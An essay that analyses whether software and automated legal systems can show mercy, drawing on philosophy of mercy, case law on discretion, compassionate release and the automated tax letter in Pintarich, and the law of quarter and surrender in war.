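Markosian disagrees with Rainbolt about one of Rainbolt's own examples, in which a Nazi doctor whose job is to torture children feels compassion for one of them and leaves her alone. Rainbolt thinks this is clearly mercy, but Markosian thinks it clearly isn't, because torturing her would have been wrong. Under Perry's definition it is mercy, provided nobody else was controlling the doctor's choice and he had at first meant to torture her. Markosian attributes the disagreement to their having different kinds of permission in mind, with Rainbolt thinking of what is normal for such a doctor and Markosian of what is moral. He says that where the context leaves open which kind is relevant, there is no fact about whether the act was merciful.

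An engineer might say that a lenient program could not have pressed the debtor for payment, because its code ruled that out. A lawyer might say that it could have, because the loan contract allowed it. On Markosian's view, both may be right, since they are using "could" in different senses. But he also holds that mercy requires compassion, which neither the code nor the contract provides.

Markosian suggests a test called Mercy Court, in which someone who claims to have shown mercy takes a truth serum and must then persuade the recipient that he did. He must be able to say that he could have been harsher and that he held back out of compassion. It isn't enough that he believed harsher treatment was impermissible. By this standard, a clerk who gives a debtor more time only because the rules forbid anything else has not shown mercy, and neither has a program built to work the same way. Markosian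 also denies that "could" means physical possibility, partly because most people want mercy to be compatible with determinism. The mere fact that a program's output follows from its inputs therefore doesn't rule out mercy.

### The argument from compulsion

A short argument against merciful machines runs as follows:

1. An act is merciful only if the giver's choice was free of external constraint.
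2. A machine constraint is an external constraint on the machine.
3. A lenient act that a machine constraint compels is therefore not the machine's mercy.

Campagna (2021), in *The Miracle of Mercy*, accepts something close to the first premise, holding that people who have to be lenient show no mercy. For Campagna, being free to withhold leniency means having no legal obligation to grant it, whereas Perry is concerned with enforcement. A law that required leniency but was never enforced would therefore rule out mercy on Campagna's account but not on Perry's.

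The premise that an effective external constraint always rules out mercy is open to doubt. Suppose the pirate relents for the captive's sake, not knowing that his crew had already resolved to overpower him if he went ahead. The crew was an external constraint that would have stopped him, so on Perry's definition the captive was never at his mercy. Yet the crew played no part in his decision, and it seems odd to call him less merciful than a pirate who made the same decision with a loyal crew. A more defensible premise is that an external constraint rules out mercy only when it explains the leniency.

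The difference matters for the collection program, which chose to wait instead of pressing for the $900 because its goal counts hardship against an action. Suppose the lender also forbids any action that causes more than 5 units of hardship. The cap rules out pressing, but the program would have waited without it. Adding the cap is enough to exclude mercy on Perry's definition but not on the weaker premise, although the program may still fail to show mercy for other reasons.

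A cap also leaves some choices open. Suppose the program could offer an instalment plan that recovers $650 and causes 4 units of hardship. Both the plan and waiting, which causes only 2 units, would satisfy the cap, and nothing external would require the program to wait. A designer can therefore guarantee a minimum of leniency and still leave room for mercy above it.

The second premise depends on what counts as external to a program. A person's scruples are internal even if strict parents instilled them, so a condition that a designer puts in a program's decision procedure might likewise count as part of the program's character. But Perry says that a debtor who can charm a creditor into anything constrains the creditor from outside, even though charm works through the creditor's own psychology. The constraint is external because one will reliably controls another. A designer who can rewrite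 a program whenever its results displease her has at least that much control.

The premise is therefore safest when someone still supervises the program. If the lender maintains separate code that blocks forbidden actions, and the program can't alter that code, the constraint is external on any reading. A learned habit of patience, in a system that its makers no longer supervise, is more like the effect of an upbringing. If the code removes the harsh act before the program considers its options, it doesn't matter whether the constraint is external, because the program doesn't have the two available acts that the definition requires.

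The argument succeeds within these limits. Leniency that comes only from a constraint enforced from outside is not the machine's mercy, though it could still be someone else's.

### Who the merciful party might be

A cap on hardship constrains the program, but if no law requires the cap, the lender can remove it and so still has the kind of unchecked choice that Perry describes. If a statute imposes the cap and a regulator enforces it, the lender has no more choice than the program. A software company that sells the program to lenders has no power over their debtors. The best candidate for having shown mercy is whoever can switch the cap off, usually the deployer rather than the designer.

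Legislators are another possibility. Perry, in *Pardons*, quotes the eighteenth-century penal reformer Cesare Beccaria, who thought clemency belongs to the legislator and "ought to shine in the code". Beccaria meant the legal code, but a designer who writes leniency into software in advance is doing something similar. Both are hard to fit to Perry's definition of mercy, because the people the rule will help may not yet have committed an offence or borrowed any money. In that case, they are in nobody's power, and nobody has planned to treat them harshly.

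Whether a debtor has been shown mercy depends heavily on dates. Suppose a lender has been pressing everyone in arrears and on 1 March installs the cap to spare them hardship. It had its existing debtors in its power, meant to be harsh with them and changed its mind, so it showed them mercy. Another woman borrows in April and falls behind in June. The same code gives her the same extra time, but the lender never meant to press her, so, like the son whose parent always helps, she has not been shown mercy. If the directors decide in July to remove the cap but then keep it for the debtors' sake, they show her mercy too.

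One could treat this as refuting the change-of-mind condition, since the woman's treatment in June was as good as anyone's. Perry could reply that the lender's settled policy is kindness, which is worth having even if it isn't called mercy. Either way, the condition has more to do with how the lender reached the decision than with what the debtor received.

It matters less that the lender has never heard of her. Edward III could name the men he spared, but a lender can intend to spare whichever debtors come along, just as someone who leaves water in a desert intends to help whichever travellers get lost. On Perry's account, the lender's reasons may even be selfish. If it spares debtors to win good publicity, sparing them is a means to its end, as it was for Edward. If it stops pressing them only because collection costs more than it brings in, it is like the duellist with the iron. Markosian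 would deny that either lender is merciful, because neither acts out of compassion.

The elements of mercy may also be distributed, as Perry thinks they are in a pardon. One part of the software selects the harsh action, a filter then blocks it, and the lender who installed the filter meant to spare the debtor. None of them does everything a merciful person does. If the filter runs before the selection, the software never selects anything harsh, so even this resemblance to mercy disappears. Yet the debtor gets the same letter, and it is hard to believe that the order of those two steps matters morally.

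### Systems that can change a decision

A system that weighs reasons and can revise its decisions comes closer to meeting Perry's conditions than a filter does. An automated agent might, for example, schedule court papers for Thursday, read a letter from a hospital on Wednesday, weigh the debtor's illness against the money, and cancel the papers. The schedule works much like an intention. Perry suspects that cases of mercy most often start from an intention, and he counts dropping one as a change of mind.

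New information can cause the change. Perry's example is an O. Henry story in which a lawman arrives to arrest a bank robber and finds that the man has reformed. The robber has just given himself away by opening a bank vault to save a trapped child. The lawman pretends not to know him and walks off.

Still, recalculating isn't obviously the same as relenting. Perry describes mercy as a check that people place on themselves when nobody else can check them, and the agent may have had the same goal on both days and changed only one number. But Perry accepts that Edward III showed mercy, though Edward may have done little more than notice that he cared more about his wife than about punishing Calais, so Perry can't think mercy requires a long inner struggle. He does require a motivation, meaning a state such as a desire, an emotion or an intention. All the merciful parties in his examples are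 people, so the examples don't settle whether a stored plan is an intention or only functions like one.

The intention to benefit raises a similar problem. Perry says that a full explanation of Edward's decision would include the fact that it was better for the six men. A full explanation of the collection program's decision would also include the benefit to the debtor, since without the penalty for hardship the program would press the debtor and collect $900. But a full explanation of why a thermostat turns off the heating would mention that the room was warm enough, and a thermostat doesn't intend anyone's comfort. So this kind of explanation isn't enough to show that a machine means to help.

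A designer could also imitate the change of mind by having the program send every debtor a summons and then withdraw it. This would have the drama that Perry associates with mercy, but the program would have been written never to enforce the summons. It would also frighten people for no reason. The change-of-mind condition may help define mercy, but it is a poor design goal.

Even an agent with real intentions would need unchecked power to show mercy. If a supervisor reliably overrules its harsh decisions, the debtor is not at the agent's mercy. Meeting this condition would require removing the supervisor, not improving the agent's reasoning.

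### Mercy and arbitrary power

People have a reason to want fewer occasions for mercy. Perry has mixed feelings about clemency and explains them with two tests from the republican philosopher Philip Pettit. Free people can look the powerful in the eye without fear or deference, and can speak plainly to them. A prisoner who needs a pardon can do neither. Perry thinks begging for grace belongs between lords and serfs, not between a modern state and its citizens.

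Campagna describes two brothers, Harold and Dewayne Damper, who received the same sentence in 1999 for a crime they committed together and served it in the same prison. Fifteen years later both asked Obama for a pardon, and only Dewayne got one. Campagna calls the outcome obviously unfair but argues that it did not violate the rule of law, because a pardon suspends a legal rule in one case much as a miracle suspends a law of nature. Tuckness and Parrish (2014) trace the decline of mercy in public life to Enlightenment ideas of impartiality and equality. Those ideas are most attractive in cases like this one.

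An enforced limit on what a program may do to debtors removes some of the lender's power over them, and with it the lender's opportunity to show mercy in those matters. Debtors should usually welcome this, because they can now count on what they previously had to hope for. Mercy can still be good where someone already has unchecked power, since a pirate's captive, for example, has nothing else to hope for.

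Perry thinks states should keep arbitrary pardons. In Perry (2019), in *The Pardon Paradox*, and at greater length in *Pardons*, he argues that even the best set of rules will require some bad results, because a code that handled every case correctly would be too complicated to follow. Perry gives the example of a town that bans parking near its market until 11 a.m., although the market sometimes closes early. If officials excused everyone who parked there after an early closing, drivers would stop relying on the sign. If they never excused anyone, they would punish some people pointlessly. His solution is to set such rules aside in some cases but not in others like them, and to leave this power unchecked so that nobody can predict its use. In a piece on the British power of mercy, he concludes that "we need more mercy not less."

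The argument supports unpredictable leniency, but it doesn't show that the unpredictability must come from a ruler's will. A lottery could excuse one such driver in ten. No driver could count on winning, and none would have to plead with an official. The lottery would not be merciful by Perry's own definition, since it has no intentions, but it would protect the rule just as well.

Many defenders of mercy, however, value it as a response to something having gone badly wrong, which a lottery can't detect. Walker (1995), in *The Quiddity of Mercy*, describes mercy as benign interference "when the programming of the system seems to be having unacceptable effects". Campagna compares the person who grants pardons to the operator of an automatic train, who has nothing to do until the system fails. The operator needs judgement and the authority to override the system, but can have both while being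 supervised. On Perry's definition, effective supervision would stop the operator's interventions from being acts of mercy, though that seems to make no difference to the passengers.

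## Discretion and rules in law

Campagna's train operator can override an automatic system but still answers to a supervisor. Courts, ministries and tax offices have long tried, similarly, to give their officials both rules and some freedom to depart from them. How much freedom officials need depends partly on why rules go wrong.

### Why general rules misfire

In the fifth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that equity is needed because laws have to be general, but on some matters no general statement is correct. The lawmaker therefore legislates for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes give the wrong result. Aristotle blames neither the lawmaker nor the law, because the problem comes from the variety of human actions. He says that a judge should decide an unusual case as the lawmaker would have. He compares equity to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos,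 which bent to fit the stone.

Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law that punishes wounding someone with iron. Nobody could list every size and kind of iron object in a lifetime, so the law has to say only "iron". A man who hits somebody while wearing an iron ring is then guilty under the law as written, although he hasn't done the wrong the lawmaker had in mind.

The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer described the fault more exactly in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A rule has a factual condition that triggers it and a purpose that justifies it, and the two never match perfectly. For example, a restaurant owner whose customers have complained about a dog might ban dogs to prevent disturbances. The rule covers too much, because it keeps out quiet dogs, and too little, because it lets in noisy people.

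The owner could avoid both errors by ignoring the sign and asking whether each arrival is likely to annoy the diners. But then the sign would only be a rule of thumb. For Schauer, a real rule is one people follow even when doing so doesn't serve its purpose, so anyone who adopts rules accepts some bad results. Adopting rules may still be right, since the waiter at the door may have poor judgement and customers like to know in advance whether they can bring the dog.

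Rules of leniency also cover some people they shouldn't and miss some they should cover. A lender's program that gives every debtor in hospital extra time to pay will help a rich man having cosmetic surgery but not a woman nursing her dying husband at home.

Correcting a rule can mean punishing more harshly as well as more leniently. Tasioulas points out that rules also let some people off too lightly, and that some courts have used equity to punish acts that no existing law covered. Scotland's High Court, for example, claimed a power to punish obviously criminal acts that nobody had ever prosecuted. Yet most defenders of equity want judges to correct criminal penalties only downwards. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that this is because a close look at someone's life usually reveals more obstacles to acting well than aggravating facts. Tasioulas instead cites the principle of legality,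 under which courts may punish people only by standards announced beforehand. Raising a penalty after the act violates that principle, but a judge can lower it without wronging the offender.

A designer could build in the same asymmetry by letting a system depart from its rule in a person's favour but never against them. This is easy to enforce, because separate code can compare the proposed penalty with the standard one and reject anything higher. The designer still has to decide when the system should reduce the penalty.

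### What kind of discretion mercy needs

H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A bus is plainly a vehicle, but a child's electric toy car may or may not be. Whoever made the rule probably never thought about toy cars, so never chose between a quiet park and the children's fun. Hart thinks all rule-makers are in this position, because they can't foresee every combination of facts and haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. A judge has discretion in the uncertain cases and must make a fresh choice.

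This explains why an official needs judgement to apply a ground for mercy such as critical illness, which has both clear and unclear cases. But it doesn't explain mercy itself, which usually begins after a rule has produced a clear result. For example, Sharanda Jones's score of 46 was clear, and so was the life sentence that followed from it.

Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, distinguished three senses of discretion in *The Model of Rules* (1967). A sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in the sense that he must use judgement. A baseball umpire has it in the sense that nobody can reverse his ruling. Dworkin calls both senses weak. A sergeant who may take any five men has strong discretion, because his orders contain no standard for choosing. People can still criticise him for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but they can't accuse him of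 disobeying.

Dworkin argued that judges rarely have strong discretion, because legal principles still bind them when no rule settles a case. He cited the New York case of *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), in which a young man had poisoned his grandfather to inherit under the grandfather's will. The statute on wills entitled the murderer to the inheritance, but the court refused it to him on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

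On Card's and Harrison's views, a merciful person needs strong discretion, because they must be free to refuse leniency even when the case for it is good. Perry's definition requires something closer to the umpire's position, since an effective appeal court would be an external constraint. Tasioulas's judge mostly needs only judgement. She decides whether a ground for mercy is present and whether anything outweighs it, and a higher court can correct her mistakes. Judgement is the easiest of the three to give to a machine, since designers can supply a standard and test how well the system applies it.

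### Mandatory sentences

American legislatures have tried to eliminate discretion in sentencing. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down existing death penalty laws, largely because juries had so little guidance that chance seemed to determine which few defendants they condemned. North Carolina responded by making death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson received that sentence for his part in a robbery, although he had stayed in the car while a companion shot a cashier. He said that one of the other men had hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Two of the four robbers pleaded guilty to lesser charges and avoided the death penalty.

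In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down North Carolina's mandatory death penalty for first-degree murder by five votes to four. In the lead opinion, three justices objected that the law treated convicted people as "a faceless, undifferentiated mass", and required that whoever passes a death sentence be able to consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime. They also noted that under earlier mandatory laws, jurors had often acquitted guilty defendants whom they didn't want to see hanged. Those laws had therefore moved discretion from the sentence to the verdict, where nobody could guide it.

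Two years later, in *Lockett v. Ohio*, the Court rejected a law that let judges spare a murderer the death penalty only for one of three listed reasons. The Court held that a defendant must be allowed to present any fact about her character or the crime that might count in her favour. A sentencing program that considered only a fixed list of reasons would fail this test in a death penalty case, however long the list was.

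Neither decision entitles anyone to mercy, because a jury can hear everything and still vote for death. *Woodson* did not help Jones because the Court declined in *Harmelin v. Michigan* (1991) to extend the requirement to prison sentences for adults. The Court upheld mandatory life without parole in that case for possessing more than 650 grams of cocaine.

### Policies and the duty to listen

English law allows officials to make rules for themselves, within limits. The leading case concerns grants towards new industrial plant, which an Act of 1966 allowed the Board of Trade to make. The Board had decided not to pay for any item costing less than £25. A company that sold industrial gases had spent more than £4 million in three years on metal cylinders costing about £20 each. It argued that an authority with a discretion may not bind itself to a fixed rule in this way, which lawyers call fettering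 discretion.

The House of Lords rejected the argument in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970). Lord Reid found nothing in the Act to guide the choice between eligible applicants, so the minister who had taken over the scheme could adopt a limiting rule, provided that he acted in good faith and genuinely exercised his discretion. Lord Reid saw no great difference between a policy and a rule. He thought a large office that has dealt with many similar applications will almost certainly develop a precise policy, and he had no objection if the authority is "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The officials had considered everything the company put to them, and the House did not rule that they had to pay. Viscount Dilhorne thought it rather pointless to make the Board receive applications that were bound to fail under its policy.

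A program could lawfully apply the £25 limit. The minister would fail Lord Reid's condition if the application form had no room for an argument nobody had foreseen, or if nobody who could make an exception read the applicants' arguments.

The House of Lords later took the same approach to prisoners. In 1983 the Home Secretary announced that people serving more than five years for violence or drug trafficking would get parole only in exceptional circumstances, which he did not define. Lord Scarman held in *Findlay* that a prisoner could expect only to have officials examine his case individually under whatever lawful policy the minister had adopted. The undefined exception helped to keep the policy lawful, but it gave prisoners very little on which to base a case, and officials could consider each one with an open mind and still refuse nearly all of them.

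### Extraordinary and compelling reasons

The United States has a written list of reasons for early release that comes close to specifying grounds for mercy. Under a 1984 law, a federal court may shorten a prison sentence for "extraordinary and compelling reasons", which is usually called compassionate release. Congress left the job of describing these reasons and giving examples to the Sentencing Commission, which writes the federal guidelines. Congress itself excluded only one reason, the prisoner's rehabilitation "alone". Reform, which Tasioulas connects with repentance as a ground for mercy, can therefore support a request but is not sufficient by itself.

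The Commission's 2007 list covered terminal illness, permanent disability, decline through ageing, and the loss of the only relative who could care for the prisoner's young children. It ended with a catch-all for other reasons, but only the director of the Bureau of Prisons could use it, and only the Bureau could ask a court to release anyone. The Marshall Project (2026), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, cites a 2013 government report that found an average of 24 releases a year. In 2018 Congress allowed prisoners to apply to a judge themselves, and in the 2024 fiscal year judges granted 481 applications. Much of the increase probably came from letting prisoners apply, since the statutory standard had stayed the same, although the Commission had added to its list in 2023.

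The catch-all no longer depends on the Bureau. The US Sentencing Commission's present wording covers any other circumstance or combination of circumstances "similar in gravity" to those on the list. The listed reasons show how serious a new reason must be but don't limit what it may be about. A designer could write a rule of leniency this way, with worked examples and an instruction to treat equally grave cases alike. The system would have to compare very different misfortunes, such as one prisoner's blindness and the loss of a carer for another's child, but its designers wouldn't have to foresee them all.

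The 2023 revision also made an unusually long sentence a possible ground for reducing a prison term. A judge could consider a change in the law if the prisoner had served at least ten years and would receive a far shorter sentence today, but only after fully reviewing the prisoner's individual circumstances.

Daniel Rutherford hoped to benefit from this. In 2003, at 25, he committed two armed robberies. He hurt nobody and took a watch and about $1,300 in cash and other jewellery. He received more than 42 years, including a mandatory 32 for using a gun. In 2018 Congress cut the mandatory part of such a sentence to 14 years, but not for people already sentenced. Johnnie Carter, a bank robber serving 70 years, was in the same position. The trial court called him a model prisoner.

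In *Rutherford v. United States* (2026), the US Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against both men. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the gap between old and new sentences was not extraordinary, because reduced penalties normally apply only to later cases, and not compelling, because Congress had deliberately left the old sentences in place. Judges may not count the gap even in combination with other reasons. If they could, Barrett argued, a judge who thought a mandatory sentence too harsh could treat its harshness as a reason for release.

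Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied in dissent that whether reasons are extraordinary is a question "of degree, not of kind". Everybody ages, falls ill and loses relatives, yet the majority accepts that these common events can justify release. She argued that ordinary facts can add up to an extraordinary case. Judges had rarely granted release under the new provision, doing so 98 times in a year when prisoners filed 3,015 motions.

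Suppose a judge gives each reason a weight and releases the prisoner if the total is high enough. Sotomayor would let the gap in sentences add to the total, while Barrett sets its weight at zero, whatever the other weights are. In Perry's terms, judges then keep first-order discretion over release but have less second-order discretion over which reasons to consider.

Aristotle's judge corrects a law by asking what the lawmaker would have wanted. Here the lawmakers had considered the prisoners with old sentences and chosen not to include them, which makes Barrett's position stronger than a plain refusal to bend a rule. But Congress had only declined to reduce all the old sentences automatically. It had not barred judges from reducing one after studying the prisoner's case. The two men made this point, and Barrett responded mostly by warning where it might lead.

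The ruling also separates mercy from equity, although Barrett did not use those terms. The argument that a sentence is outdated is one of equity, because it concerns how much punishment the crime deserves. Illness, old age and family trouble, which Barrett described as the heartland of compassionate release, are closer to grounds for mercy. She left open whether other kinds of reasons might qualify. A prisoner whose main complaint is that Congress has since reduced the penalty must now ask the president, who can still grant clemency on that ground, as Obama did under his clemency initiative.

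According to the law firm Bracewell (2026), the Court excluded another kind of reason the same day, in *Fernandez v. United States*, because Congress had provided a separate remedy in habeas corpus. Some prisoners had already gone home when the Court ruled. Anthony Bailey, one of about a dozen people whom the *Rutherford* decision could directly affect, may have to return to prison (Johnson, 2026, *This man is a bus driver and grandfather*).

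### A remission that nobody decided on

An Australian case raised the question of whether leniency has legal effect if no official meant to grant it. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the tax office about $1.16 million, of which about $335,000 was interest for late payment. The Commissioner of Taxation may cancel such interest on several grounds. One is that the taxpayer was not at fault for the delay and took reasonable steps to limit its effects. This statute also has a catch-all as its last ground, which applies when cancelling the interest is "otherwise appropriate".

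Pintarich's accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. On 8 December the office sent a letter agreeing to accept $839,115.43, which it described as including interest, by the end of January. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from a bank and paid on time. In May 2016 the office decided to cancel only a very small part of the interest.

The official handling the request, a Mr Celantano, had typed some details into a template, and a computer system produced and sent the letter. He hadn't read it and couldn't explain how the sentence about interest got there. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax itself. He also believed, wrongly, that he had no authority to cancel so much interest.

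In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia held by two to one that the tax office had never made a decision about the interest. The majority agreed with Pintarich about the natural reading of the letter. But they said a decision requires both a conclusion reached by somebody and an outward act expressing it, and nobody had reached a conclusion. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) traces this test to an earlier immigration case. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such mix-ups were unlikely to be common.

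Justice Duncan Kerr disagreed. He thought the usual idea that a decision involves a human mental process was becoming outdated as agencies automated their work. Celantano had the authority to cancel the interest, he had deliberately caused the letter to go out, and nothing in it would have warned Pintarich of a mistake. In Kerr's view, an agency should not be able to disown a letter by pointing to thoughts the recipient couldn't have known about.

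The High Court refused to hear a further appeal. A commentary published by the Tax Institute (2018) called the debate over what counts as a decision intellectually engaging but of no practical help in running a modern tax system. *Deliberation and automation* also argues for a more flexible and modern interpretation of "decision".

The majority's test resembles Perry's condition that a merciful person must intend to spare someone. It seems right as an account of mercy, since nobody at the tax office had shown Pintarich any, but it is much less attractive as a test of whether he could rely on the letter. A lenient outcome can bind an agency even if nobody was being merciful, and legislatures can make this explicit. Australia's law on business names already treats certain decisions made by computer as decisions of the agency. Without such a law, people who receive automated leniency may lose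 it once an official looks at the file.

*Pintarich* doesn't settle what would happen if a program assessed the request itself. The computer in that case filled in a form letter, and the outcome depended on the official's evidence about his own state of mind. With a fully automated system, there might be no such evidence.

### Rules where reasons run out

Tasioulas suggests legal rules that would apply only in balanced cases, where neither justice nor mercy outweighs the other. An offender who receives the full sentence in such a case can't complain that it was irrational, and he is no worse off than he would be in a system that never showed mercy. He has a better complaint that the judge's personality decided the sentence. In private life, people settle balanced choices by their own inclinations and nobody minds, but Tasioulas thinks a court that does so may fail to respect the offender.

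Tasioulas does not think that offenders need to know in advance how much mercy to expect, because mercy guides the judge who passes sentence, not the citizen who is deciding how to behave. Parking rules are different, since drivers need to know what a sign means before they park. The rules on mercy he has in mind would only settle cases that the reasons for and against leniency leave undecided. One country might provide that a gravely ill offender always receives the shorter sentence in such a case, and another that he never does, and the choice would show how much each society values mercy.

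A rule that makes a compassionate judge impose a longer sentence than she prefers damages her integrity and self-respect. Tasioulas quotes the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that people "do violence to themselves" when they act against their moral character. The judge's preference is more than a taste, because she can't help seeing compassion as the weightier consideration, even though she knows that reason doesn't require her to rank it higher. Tasioulas isn't satisfied by the reply that she chose the job or could withdraw from criminal cases, because a decent institution shouldn't put undue pressure on the people who work in it. He thinks that each legal tradition may have to resolve the conflict for itself.

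The objection that tie-breaking rules cost an agent its self-respect doesn't apply to an ordinary program, which has none to lose, so the case for such rules is stronger. A system with a trained tendency towards leniency is only a slightly harder case. MacIntosh (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality*, argues that a machine's ends deserve respect only if it can suffer when it fails to achieve them. By that test, overriding this tendency does no harm to a system that feels nothing.

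People who work with the machine may still bear a moral burden. A judge who has to sign a sentence calculated by a program is in much the same position as one who has to follow a rule. The scruples of people who apply the law can also be useful. Jurors who acquitted guilty defendants to save them from hanging gave legislators evidence that the penalty was too harsh. A program would have convicted those defendants, and legislators would have had to learn this some other way.

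### The case for automating the law

MacIntosh, a philosopher, defends automation on much broader grounds than Tasioulas's argument would support. He thinks anyone who believes in the rule of law should want machines to make, administer and enforce as much of the law as possible. The purpose of the rule of law is for everyone to live by impartial principles, but human officials are biased and weak-willed, and they get tired. Machines could apply the same principles without these failings. People would still have to design the machines, but they could do so at leisure, with colleagues and interest groups checking their work.

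One of MacIntosh's examples is a sentencing program that bases mercy on remorse. A human interviewer rates the offender's remorse from one to ten, and the program gives lighter sentences for higher scores. MacIntosh admits that this may look crude, but he suggests that people might come to find it good enough, since morality and law leave a lot of latitude. Trying to build such a program could also show people how little detail their own standards contain.

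Suppose the program starts from ten years and takes off six months for each point. An offender who scores two gets nine years. If a doctor then finds that the offender has a year to live, the program has no input for that fact, so running it again produces the same nine years. A court that relied on the program alone would be refusing to listen, which Lord Reid said an authority must not do, even though the program shows no bias between offenders with the same score.

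MacIntosh points out that police, judges and legislators all have limited roles, so no single machine needs to do everything. He could therefore reply that the program could handle ordinary cases while an official heard anyone with something new to say. English law would probably accept this arrangement, but it brings back the human partiality that automation was supposed to remove. The official could also end up with a large share of the cases, since most offenders will have something they regard as new. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti raise a related objection to autonomous weapons, which leave no official on the spot to reconsider.

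MacIntosh also considers the view that law consists less of clear rules than of continuing argument about what unclear rules mean. He thinks a machine could judge cases even if this view is right. It could pick at random from the interpretations the parties propose, search past cases for statements that support the result, and present them as its reasons. People who didn't know about the random choice might find the judgment perfectly plausible. Human judges, he says, also tend to find one reading right and then look for authorities to justify it.

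The comparison is weak for mercy, because a judge's sense of what is right can respond to the offender's illness or history and a random choice can't. Lord Reid also required a genuine exercise of discretion, and a coin toss with reasons added afterwards hardly seems to be one. Chance is easier to defend in the balanced cases that worry Tasioulas, because it at least doesn't depend on the judge's personality. But a court that used it there should say so.

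MacIntosh opposes machines that obey every law blindly. He argues that understanding what law is includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, and he doubts that another law could always specify when. A machine that took a full part in the legal system would need moral judgement of its own. Such a machine could respond to the dying offender in a way the remorse program can't. But its designers would have to let it set aside the sentencing rule, so the rule would no longer constrain it.

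## Quarter and surrender in the law of war

MacIntosh's ideal machine would sometimes set a rule aside, but the law of war has turned one kind of leniency into a rule. Victors once chose whether to give quarter, which means sparing the lives of beaten enemies. Now they must give it, and refusing can be a war crime. The rule lists the facts that trigger it and makes no exception for emergencies. Quarter looks like the best candidate for a machine constraint, if any form of leniency can become one.

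### How a favour became a duty

In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius wrote that the law of nations allowed victors to kill prisoners and even people trying to surrender, but in later chapters he urged victors to spare them as a matter of conscience. The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel held in *The Law of Nations* (1758) that once an enemy has laid down his arms and surrendered, nobody has a right to kill him unless he has committed some enormous breach of the law of nations.

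The first modern code of the laws of war was the Union's *Instructions for the Government of Armies of the United States*, issued on 24 April 1863 during the American Civil War. It is known as the Lieber Code, after its main author, the law professor Francis Lieber. Under Article 60, troops could not resolve out of hatred or revenge to give no quarter, and no unit could declare that it would give none. But a commander could still order his men to refuse quarter "in great straits", when he could not save his own force and also "cumber himself with prisoners". A raiding party with no food or guards to spare could lawfully keep shooting at men who were trying to surrender.

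The code also let soldiers withhold quarter because of what an enemy or his side had done. According to a summary by the reference publisher EBSCO, enemies who gave no quarter or who attacked in Union uniform could expect none. Captors could still put to death a prisoner they had spared if they discovered within three days that he belonged to a corps that gave no quarter. But even troops who were refusing quarter could not kill men lying disabled on the ground or prisoners taken by other troops.

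The Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 dropped the exception for great straits. Article 23(c) forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has laid down his arms, or has no means of defence left, and has "surrendered at discretion". Article 23(d) forbids declaring that there will be no quarter. Surrendering at discretion had meant surrendering without terms and leaving one's fate to the victor. The drafters kept the phrase but no longer let the victor choose whether to spare those who surrendered.

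The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is more detailed. Article 40 forbids ordering that there shall be no survivors, threatening the enemy with such an order, and conducting hostilities on that basis. Article 41 protects individual enemies who are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. It also settles the case that troubled Lieber, in which troops capture prisoners in unusual conditions and can't evacuate them. The troops must release the prisoners and take feasible precautions for their safety, even though they may have to fight the same men again.

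The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but customary law also prohibits attacks on enemies who have surrendered, and it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The US Army's 1956 field manual already barred commanders from killing prisoners because they slowed the march or needed guards.

The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court, made violations of both Hague rules crimes that the court can try. The crimes are killing or wounding a combatant who has surrendered unconditionally, and declaring that no quarter will be given. Only someone with effective command or control over the forces he addresses can commit the second crime. A private who shouts "no prisoners" is therefore not guilty of it, though he is guilty of the first crime if he then shoots a combatant who has surrendered.

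On Card's view, a soldier who accepts a surrender today can hardly be showing mercy, because he has no right to refuse. Perry's definition gives a less tidy answer, since it depends on enforcement. A man who surrenders in a trench at night, to a captor who knows that no court will ever hear of it, is at that captor's mercy whatever the Protocol provides. (Sparing an enemy whom the law still permits a soldier to kill is a separate matter, because no rule requires it.)

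### The test for being out of the fight

Article 41 forbids attacking anyone whom the attacker recognises as *hors de combat*, or should recognise as such in the circumstances. A person qualifies on any one of three grounds:

- he is in the power of an adverse party
- he clearly expresses an intention to surrender
- he is unconscious, or so badly wounded or sick that he can't defend himself

In each case the person must also abstain from hostile acts and not try to escape. Let *P*, *S* and *I* stand for the three grounds, *A* for a hostile act and *E* for an attempted escape. The person is protected when (*P* ∨ *S* ∨ *I*) ∧ ¬*A* ∧ ¬*E* is true. A program can evaluate that formula almost instantly, but a person or machine must first determine whether each of the five variables is true or false.

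The first ground certainly covers prisoners. An official commentary published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, extends it to any defenceless adversary, whether or not he has laid down his arms. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, rejects the extension, arguing that a conscious soldier whom nobody has detained can still kill and, however hopeless his position, chooses whether to go on fighting. The dispute affects whether an armed drone may attack a soldier caught in the open with no weapon that can reach it. He seems about as defenceless as anyone could be, so he may already be protected under the commentary's reading, while Wood's would require him to signal surrender first.

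Several signals of surrender are widely recognized. Infantry lay down their arms and raise their hands, or wave a white flag. Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, adds that tank crews typically turn the turret to the rear, open the hatches and stand on or beside the vehicle, while a submarine surfaces and flies a white flag as its crew comes on deck. Wood thinks a pilot can surrender by waggling the aircraft's wings, but Sparrow says there is no widely agreed way for an aircraft to surrender. Retreating isn't surrender, and neither is ceasing fire, which soldiers often do in the hope that a stronger enemy will overlook them.

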